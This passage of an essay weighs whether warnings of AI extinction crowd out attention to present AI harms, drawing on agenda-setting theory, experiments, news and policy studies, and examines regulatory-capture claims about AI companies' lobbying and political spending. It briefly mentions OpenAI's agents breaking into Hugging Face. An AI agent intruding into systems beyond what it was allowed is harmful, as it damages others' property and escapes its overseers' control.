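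The communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned this idea into an equation. He called the contest zero-sum, meaning that one issue can gain only what others lose. An American network's evening news had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average respondent offered no more than four or five. In a simplified form of Zhu's model with two issues,

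change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P

where P is the share of the public most concerned about one issue and Q the share most concerned about its rival. M is the amount of recent news about the issue, N is the amount about its rival, and b and c measure how strongly news moves people. The first term represents people whom the news recruits from the rival issue, and the second represents those who defect to it.

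Suppose 30 percent of people care most about AI's present harms and 40 percent care most about extinction. Newspapers print 10 stories about present harms and 20 about extinction, and b and c are both 0.01. The share who care most about present harms then gains 4 percentage points (0.01 × 10 × 40) and loses 6 (0.01 × 20 × 30), so it falls from 30 to 28 percent.

Zhu tested the model on three issues that worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He compared 16 polls with the stories on the front page of the New York Times and on three networks' evening news. News about either the deficit or the war reduced concern about the other, as he expected. But news about either increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six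 relationships as competitive, although two of those were not statistically significant. The polls also favoured his theory, because they asked for the most important problem facing the country, so a person who answered "the war" couldn't also answer "the deficit".

Even in Zhu's data, news about one danger can increase concern about another when journalists connect the two. A story about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face might make readers more suspicious of everything else the company does, or use up all their interest in the company.

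The sinking of South Korea's Sewol ferry in 2014 is a closer parallel for the critics. Koreans could blame the government or the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu, and over the next four months, attention to one displaced attention to the other in online news, on blogs and on Twitter. Critics fear that AI companies similarly escape attention when people blame the machine.

### Why worry may not run out

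Climate researchers have tested a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people who start to worry about one threat worry less about others. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again during the pandemic, in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about the climate had fallen, and the sample rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

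The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, cites evidence that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts, and that people discussed the climate less online. It describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) contrasts the finite pool with a rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, which predicts that a person frightened by one risk becomes more alert to others.

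AI extinction risk and biased software have more in common than a virus and climate change, since many of the same companies are involved in both. This may help worry spread from one to the other, but it also means that the two issues compete for the same reporters and hearings. The climate research is a good reason to doubt that fear of one threat automatically displaces concern about another, but it can't show that this doesn't happen with AI.

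### Shares and numbers

Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in a month, and 300 of them concern present harms. A warning of extinction then draws much more coverage to AI, and the monthly total rises to 3,000, of which 700 concern present harms. Their share has fallen from 30 to 23 percent, but their number has more than doubled. A critic can use the same accurate counts to argue that extinction has crowded out present harms, and an opponent can use them to argue that the alarm gave those harms more publicity than ever.

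Neither figure shows whether displacement occurred, because displacement means that present harms get less attention than they would otherwise have had. If newspapers would have published 900 articles about present harms without the alarm, it displaced 200 of them, even though the number rose. If they would have published 300, the alarm added 400. Researchers can't observe what would have happened that month without the alarm, so they have to estimate it by comparing similar people, newspapers or legislatures that heard different amounts about extinction.

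### What people worry about

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi compared individuals in this way in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

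One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content rather than style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked, on a five-point scale, how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The second study therefore asked two separate questions, on ten-point scales, about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. The third study used all three questions.

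Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study it also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points, as affect generalisation would predict. In the third study the rise was 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four significant results by chance. People in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

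One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. After the correction, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05 and too close to it to dismiss the result. But the third study found a rise of 0.11 points, small enough to be due to chance. Its published figures imply 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point measures of immediate risk.

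The results of the second and third studies differ by more than chance would easily explain. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each rated only one statement about each kind of risk, whereas participants in the third rated every statement. Answers to the question about impact may also have been easy to sway. The impact of a biased hiring program seems smaller to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, but that person may be no less willing to ban it. Hoes and Gilardi's title is slightly stronger than their conclusion that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

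A more basic limit of the experiments is that participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas a legislature has time to address only some of them. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to a legislator's problem, but Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Five headlines are also very little compared with years of coverage, and even the control group had lived through the AI coverage of 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but regards agenda-setting, funding and regulation as open questions.

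For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they gave 1,063 Americans 15 questions each, and for every question the respondent had to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

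The test used only three messages per theme, so one clumsy slogan can sharply lower a theme's average. A single line about an AI therapist did this to mental health. The test also measured what might move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, which is different from what gets their attention. Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction got plenty of attention less than a year later.

Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who take extinction risk seriously, concluded that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead. If others follow their advice, fear of catastrophe will bring more publicity to present harms, although critics may object to their concerns being used to promote another cause. An earlier survey that the paper draws on, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, suggests that both sides compete for attention with issues the public considers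 more important. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

Some older evidence comes from internet searches. After the risk of extinction from AI entered the news in spring 2023, Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose, while those for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches about the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other subjects, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model can't account for everything else that prompts searches, such as a lawsuit or a new product, so it is weak evidence either way. Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time they were attacking talk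 of extinction.

### What newspapers cover

In one study, few news articles about AI's negative effects mentioned existential risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that reported negative effects of AI and categorize those effects. Of 16,312 such articles, 7.2 percent mentioned existential risks. Half mentioned societal risks, chiefly economic harm and political deception, and a third mentioned risks to legal rights. Discrimination alone appeared in 13 percent.

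Environmental damage appeared in only 1.9 percent of articles, so campaigners against data centres had more reason to feel ignored than campaigners against biased software. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent of articles versus 6.8) and less about the environment (0.7 percent versus 2.4).

These figures count against the idea that extinction filled the newspapers, but they don't test displacement, because they combine almost three years of coverage. Coverage of discrimination could have fallen when coverage of extinction rose, and the totals would look the same. Allaham and colleagues also left the category of structure and power out of their comparison, because GPT-4o was poor at recognising articles about it. The figures may therefore omit many articles about the dominance of a few AI companies, a subject that matters a great deal to the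 critics.

The categories can mislead because they group different complaints together. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries. Among American outlets, those on the right mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often than those on the left, in 36 percent of articles compared with 25 percent. But left-leaning outlets described a wrongful arrest after a face recognition error, which is the kind of harm Joy Buolamwini campaigns about, while right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour.

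The AI safety category has a similar problem. Under that heading, left-leaning outlets discussed chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets discussed human extinction. Counting every AI safety article as one about extinction would greatly overstate how much coverage extinction gets.

Two studies compare earlier with later coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after ChatGPT appeared. Language of warning became up to three times as common. But journalists increasingly wrote about "AI risks" without saying which risks they meant, so we can't tell from the increase whether catastrophe or present harms gained attention.

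*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) is more useful here because it separates short-term from long-term risks in Swedish opinion articles. The number of articles rose from January 2023. Those about short-term risks increased most, those about long-term risks increased modestly, and the majority made no argument about risk. This is the opposite of what a critic would predict, though it covers only the opinion pages of one small country. It also predates September 2026, when extinction received far more coverage, so it can't show what happens when the subject dominates the news.

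### What governments discuss

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published through the National Science and Technology Council (2016), describes a future in which people have lost control of superintelligent machines and are "extinct at worst". It also notes that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to these fears. The report is the best-known American document on AI from that year, and it doesn't fit Kayser-Bril's claim that officials used to leave societal collapse out of the risks of AI.

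But the officials wrote that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems, while paying for some longer-term research. Kayser-Bril is therefore wrong that nobody in government had mentioned the danger, but right that it had little influence.

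This weakens his explanation of what happened next. Industry leaders were already warning about AI in 2016, and officials heard them but were not persuaded. The council thought human-level AI was at least decades away, but by 2023 GPT-4 had made that forecast look much less reliable.

The evidence from 2023 is mixed. At the British summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together, so present harms were displaced at least within that event. But between June and November, members of the US Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill is easy and most bills fail, so this shows only that legislators still thought present harms were worth sponsoring bills on.

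Foundations also kept funding the critics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, went from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this funding before the alarm. But the grants rule out the idea that the alarm quickly deprived these groups of funds.

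Some politicians have adopted the objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* describes a finding by a committee of Britain's House of Lords that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee added that it could not rule out catastrophe.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of government documents, covers 684 proposed and enacted American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. System security, robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change) and governance failures received the most attention. Environmental harm, the devaluation of human work and the risks that arise when many AI agents interact received very little.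 Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

A wider analysis by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covering about 1,000 mostly American documents, also found that privacy and transparency were among the best-covered risks and the centralisation of power among the least-covered. Civil-rights campaigners can therefore find a good deal about privacy and transparency in these documents, but left-wing critics who care most about corporate power, pollution and the treatment of workers are right that governments have neglected those subjects in AI policy.

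It is much less clear that fear of extinction is the reason. Governments have also neglected risks from swarms of agents, which should interest anyone who fears losing control of AI and which made headlines in the summer of 2026. The MIT researchers suggest that officials write most about risks for which they already have legal concepts and technical tools. A civil servant drafting an AI rule can borrow from decades of privacy law, but has no comparable model for limiting the power of a company that owns the best AI system.

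The documents also leave out laws that apply to everybody. A data centre's pollution may fall under ordinary environmental law, and a moderator's wages under labour law, so a harm that the AI documents don't mention may still be regulated. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which describes the pilot, explains that researchers chose a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to do the sorting after comparing five models with human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT researchers warn that the model tends to flag risks in documents that merely use the language of governance, which may have inflated the count for governance failure.

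### A trial for legislatures

None of this shows whether a legislature that hears more about extinction does less about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues could only cite the laws that politicians passed, not those they would have passed had they heard less about extinction. To find out, researchers would have to run an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's online one in legislatures, over a longer period.

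American state legislatures would suit such a trial because they have many committees and often publish recordings of their hearings. Researchers would invite committees that deal with technology, labour, policing or health, and randomly assign those that agreed to three equal groups. Throughout a legislative session, one group would receive monthly briefings on the risk of extinction from AI, another on AI's present harms, and the third on an unrelated subject, such as water supply. Any briefing takes up an hour, so without the third group researchers couldn't tell whether extinction had displaced other subjects or members had simply run out of time. Researchers would have to assign whole committees, since members of the same committee talk to each other.

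The main measure should be how many minutes committees later spend on present harms in their own hearings, as counted by people who don't know which briefing each committee received. Suppose committees briefed on water spend an average of 120 minutes on AI, including 90 on present harms. If committees briefed on extinction spend 240 minutes on AI, including 100 on present harms, the share spent on present harms is lower (42 percent rather than 75), but the time is 10 minutes longer. If they spend only 60 minutes on present harms, the extinction briefing has displaced 30 minutes of that discussion. Researchers should commit to this measure in advance, because either side could otherwise pick the figure that suits it. They should also follow bills through to a final vote, since a committee can discuss a problem such as wage theft all year without acting on it.

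Hearing records would miss the grievances that never reach a hearing, which Bachrach and Baratz called nondecisions. To catch some of them, the researchers could ask unions, tenants' associations and civil-rights groups to list every request they make to a committee. If committees briefed on extinction rejected or ignored more of these requests than other committees did, that would be the strongest evidence yet for the distraction claim. If they accepted more, that would suggest that worry about extinction had spread to present harms.

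A monthly briefing is much weaker than a national alarm, and committees that volunteer for a trial may be unusually open-minded. Researchers could therefore also study the real alarms of May 2023 and September 2026. Comparing hearings before and after each alarm would not be enough, because GPT-4 had arrived shortly before the first and the attack on Hugging Face had occurred shortly before the second. Researchers could instead compare committees that had already fixed their timetables when the warnings came with those that still had free dates. Both groups had seen the same news about the technology, but only the second could easily change its plans. If the committees with free dates then held fewer hearings on present harms than their past record would predict, and the others did not, the warnings would be the most likely cause.

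## Who gains when catastrophe is on the agenda

Committee hearings sometimes lead to laws, and a law meant to prevent AI catastrophe could enrich the companies it covers even if legislators spend as much time on present harms as before. Critics on the left and the free-market right accuse AI companies of using warnings about catastrophe to shape such laws. The companies' lobbying and spending are easier to check than their executives' private beliefs.

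### Bootleggers and Baptists

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Many of his colleagues had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, though sometimes badly. Stigler thought that industries get regulation by offering politicians votes and campaign money. He argued that they most want protection from new competitors, which is more useful to them than a subsidy because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let any new major carrier start since Congress created the board in 1938.

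The public rarely prevents this, because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers a dollar each and gives ten firms $10 million apiece. Every firm can afford lobbyists, but no customer will hire one to save a dollar.

Politicians still need a reason they can give in public. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained where they find one, using the example of laws in parts of the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists' moral argument gave politicians a public reason for laws that also made money for the bootleggers, and the two groups didn't have to meet.

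Alcohol does harm people, so the Baptists weren't wrong just because bootleggers were in the coalition. But the bootleggers' involvement is a reason to read the details of a law, because the two groups want different details. For example, after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining companies wanted power stations to have no reason to switch from their higher-sulphur coal.

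The same person can also be both a "Baptist", who supports a regulation on moral grounds, and a "bootlegger", who profits from it. A chief executive may believe that AI could kill everyone and also notice that a rule meant to prevent this would hurt a rival.

### The free-market version

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology startups, applied Yandle's terms to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists are the people who sincerely fear AI. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by startups and free open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Congress passed many new rules to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but the same banks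 became even bigger.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. When the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks dared them to slow down before any law required it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a refusal would expose the call as "just another bid for regulatory capture".

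Left-wing critics agree with Andreessen and Sacks that warnings of AI catastrophe are overblown and help the largest AI companies. But they disagree about how the warnings affect the law. Sacks thinks they produce too much regulation. Timnit Gebru also speaks of regulatory capture, but her complaint was about voluntary standards, which are hardly regulation. Andreessen also dismisses most of the left's concerns, including lost jobs and inequality. He treats competition with China as a reason to build AI faster, while the left tends to regard it as an excuse. A left-wing critic who helped Sacks defeat laws on catastrophic risk might find him opposing the next bill on biased hiring software.

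Both complaints could be true of the same law if complying with it cost OpenAI little but ruined a startup. Whether an AI law would do this depends on which firms it covers and how much it costs them.

Andreessen and Sacks also stand to gain, since investors in startups profit from light regulation, though that doesn't make them wrong. In Yandle's terms, they could be the bootleggers of deregulation, with economists who distrust governments as the Baptists.

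### Three explanations and what they predict

There are three main explanations for why an AI company warns of catastrophe. Its executives may expect to profit from the warnings, or they may sincerely believe them. The company may also be opportunistic, using the warnings when they help and ignoring them when heeding them becomes expensive, whatever its executives believe.

| | Deliberate strategy | Sincere belief | Opportunism |
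|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on catastrophe bills | Supports rules that hurt rivals more than itself | Supports rules that would reduce the danger, even at some cost to itself | Supports cheap rules and opposes expensive ones |
| Lobbying on present-harm bills | Opposes them and offers catastrophe rules instead | No clear prediction | Opposes expensive ones, using whatever argument is available |
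| Conduct when warnings cost money | Tones the warnings down | Keeps warning and accepts some losses | Keeps warning but avoids expensive action |

A company that sincerely fears extinction could support or oppose bills on present harms, because that fear implies nothing about copyright or privacy. Motives may also differ between companies. A fact helps identify a company's motive only if it is more likely under one explanation than another, and much of what critics and companies cite is not.

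### OpenAI's changing position

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of ability. Stigler said industries most want control over new competitors, which licensing provides, but Altman also said that the rules should not burden small companies and open-source developers. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

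Executives had more reason to want licences in 2025 than in 2023, whether they wanted to keep rivals out or sincerely feared the technology, because there were more rivals and the models were stronger. The change in position is easier to explain as opportunism. In 2023 regulation looked likely and it was useful to help design it, but by 2025 the White House opposed it.

OpenAI had also lobbied on the European Union's AI Act, according to documents Time magazine obtained and described in June 2023. In September 2022 the company sent European officials a paper opposing a proposal to class AI systems as "high risk" if people might mistake their output for human work. The proposal could have subjected OpenAI's text and image generators to strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such systems as high-risk by default,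 though it imposed other duties on their makers. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar result, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive.

This was ordinary lobbying against a rule on present harms, which we would expect under either deliberate strategy or opportunism. But OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman signed the statement on extinction, so the company could resist such a rule without shifting attention to human extinction.

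### California's two laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over disasters. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that Congress should deal with such risks, although Congress was not close to passing anything similar. Google and Meta opposed it too. OpenAI's chief executive had called extinction risk a global priority and Meta's chief AI scientist ridiculed the idea, but both companies lobbied against the bill. The warnings seem to have had little influence on OpenAI's lobbying.

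OpenAI's opposition to the bill is evidence against sincere belief, though a sincere person may think a particular bill is badly written. It is stronger evidence against Andreessen's theory, because the bill applied only to companies that could afford to spend $100 million on a model. In the same month, August 2024, OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill that would have required labels on AI-generated content. A company using talk of catastrophe to avoid rules on present harms would have supported the first bill and opposed AB 3211.

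Anthropic's behaviour was more ambiguous. In July 2024 it asked legislators to change the bill so that the state could act only after harm had occurred. After they narrowed the bill, Anthropic wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his own company, xAI. His support fits the fears he has expressed for years, but xAI was also trying to catch up with its rivals and might have gained from anything that slowed them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

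SB 53, the law on safety frameworks and incident reports that Newsom signed in September 2025, was milder. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed similar European or federal rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it, but Anthropic was already publishing a safety plan, so the law required little new from the company. All three explanations predict that a company will support a law it already obeys, so the endorsement doesn't help to choose between them.

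### Do the rules shut out small firms?

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a good test of the claim that laws on catastrophic risk protect large companies from smaller competitors. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Suppose that complying costs every covered company a fixed $5 million a year for lawyers, safety staff and paperwork. A company with revenue of $500 million then spends 1 percent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01 percent. Sacks fears that smaller companies will be disadvantaged in this way, but the firms he says he is defending are startups. A startup with revenue of $50 million isn't covered and pays nothing, so the law gives it a small advantage over OpenAI.

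Companies just above the threshold have the most reason to complain. If such a company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $25 million to make up for the $5 million. That might make a slow-growing firm hesitate to cross the threshold. But training a leading model costs far more than $5 million, so the price of computing power does much more than the RAISE Act to keep small firms out.

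A better version of the free-market argument objects to the number of state laws. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer has warned legislators about a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", as Quartz (2026) reported. If all 50 states passed such a law and each cost a company a separate $5 million a year, the total would be $250 million, or half the annual revenue of a company at the threshold. Much of the work would overlap, because a company can send the same safety framework to several states, and New York brought its law closer to California's before signing it. But a company that had to satisfy 50 different sets of auditors could fairly complain.

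The arithmetic gives more support to the left-wing complaint that these laws are too gentle. The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that cut this maximum to $1 million, which is 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion. Compliance costs $5 million in the example, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to risk the fine. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the weaker law, as we would expect if they were opportunists, but a company that sincerely feared catastrophe might also have welcomed it as better than nothing.

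### Audits and liability in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must explain how they meet industry safety standards and what their software can do, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). They must also pay for independent audits every year, starting in 2028. The bill passed with broad support (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Its opponents made the free-market objection that it harms innovation and "picks winners" (Reed, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*, 2026). This objection has more force here than in New York because audits cost more than publishing a document, but the law is again aimed at large developers.

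The clearest disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois was over a different bill, SB 3444. It would shield developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, from lawsuits over disasters that kill or badly injure at least 100 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The shield would apply even if AI helped somebody make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, an Anthropic lobbyist, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Fortune (2026) reported.

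A company that privately thought catastrophe impossible would have little reason to ask for protection from lawsuits about it. OpenAI's support for the bill therefore suggests that somebody there took the danger seriously, and that the company was being opportunistic in wanting somebody else to bear the cost. The bill is also an example of how companies can benefit from talk of catastrophe, since its supporters presented it as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm.

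Anthropic's opposition to the bill is some of the better evidence for sincere belief. The shield would have protected Anthropic too, just before it sold shares to the public, and a company that cared only about profit would normally have welcomed that protection. But opposing a bill in one state was a small sacrifice, and the company may have valued the contrast with OpenAI.

### Overriding the states

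Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override, or preempt, them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without replacing those laws with federal rules. The ban would have covered many state laws on deepfakes and automated hiring as well as laws on catastrophic risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in June 2026 the White House and its allies in Congress began another attempt at a ban.

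Dario Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 ban. In November 2026 he wrote that any federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company using regulation to protect itself would usually want a single federal law that blocked stricter state laws and let it use compliance as a defence in court. Amodei's position therefore suggests that he sincerely believes in the risks, though that assessment could change if Congress offers a weaker bill and he has to decide whether to support it.

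People who fear catastrophe and people who fear biased software were on the same side in the fight over preemption because the ban threatened both kinds of law, but this may not last. Mowshowitz, a writer who takes extinction very seriously, strongly opposes overriding state laws on the most advanced models. But he sees room for Congress to override the states on what he calls ordinary regulatory questions, such as content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. Such a bill would keep the state rules on catastrophe and override some of those on present harms. Congress has not passed one, but it would be a much clearer case of displacement than anything in the newspaper statistics.

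### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterms, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its large donors. Public First, a rival network, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

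PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses official filings up to 11 November, counts $36.0 million in spending on candidates by groups that want lighter regulation and $26.8 million by groups that want stronger regulation. The groups passed a further $47.0 million and $4.3 million, respectively, to other political committees. The side that wanted lighter regulation therefore put in more money on both measures. Another tracker, quoted by Stan, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

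The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in New York City. Leading the Future's side spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First's side spent $15.0 million for him, more than half its spending on candidates. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading AI companies want catastrophe laws in order to shut out competitors. If the RAISE Act protected OpenAI from its rivals, OpenAI's investors and its president, Brockman, would have had little reason to help pay for a campaign against one of the legislators who wrote it. Brockman gave the money personally, and a donor doesn't choose every race, so the company isn't responsible for all of this. But the spending came only six months after OpenAI welcomed the law, and that fits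 opportunism better than either alternative.

The motives on Anthropic's side are harder to judge, because a sincere company and a bootlegger would both pay for stronger regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. That is a small sum for the head of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. The restriction makes the gift look less like an attempt to buy a legislature, although the nonprofit can use the money to promote the same policies.

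Neither network got much for its money. Leading the Future started with about $100 million in August 2025 and ended with just over $20 million. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

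On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. If executives hoped the September warnings would draw attention away from data centres, as Lennard's remark about the timing implied, it hadn't worked two months later. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen thinks the two worries reinforced each other. He told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that are supposed to take their jobs "and maybe kill us all".

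### What the companies asked for after September

Amodei's demands grew during 2026. In January he thought that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on the pace of development agreed among democratic countries, and cooperation with governments such as China's. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. By the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted a law that would also require risk assessments and audits, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance.

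His own explanation is that the technology had become more dangerous. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence altogether. The timing doesn't show whether sincere belief or opportunism is the better explanation, because the technology and the politics changed in the same few months.

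Stigler would have been most interested in the proposal for a joint slowdown. Competition authorities normally treat an agreement between rivals to produce less as a cartel, and nobody knows whether they would allow this one, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so whoever was ahead would stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell its shares. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf argues, the industry should not be left to police itself. Amodei also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold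 back his Chinese competitors.

A sincere company might ask for the same things. If one laboratory slows down alone, a less careful one may overtake it and the danger remains, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Sacks's dare was a fair test, whatever his motives, because a company that slows down without waiting for its rivals gives up something that a bootlegger would keep. Altman seemed to accept the point when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported.

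### Whether they slowed down

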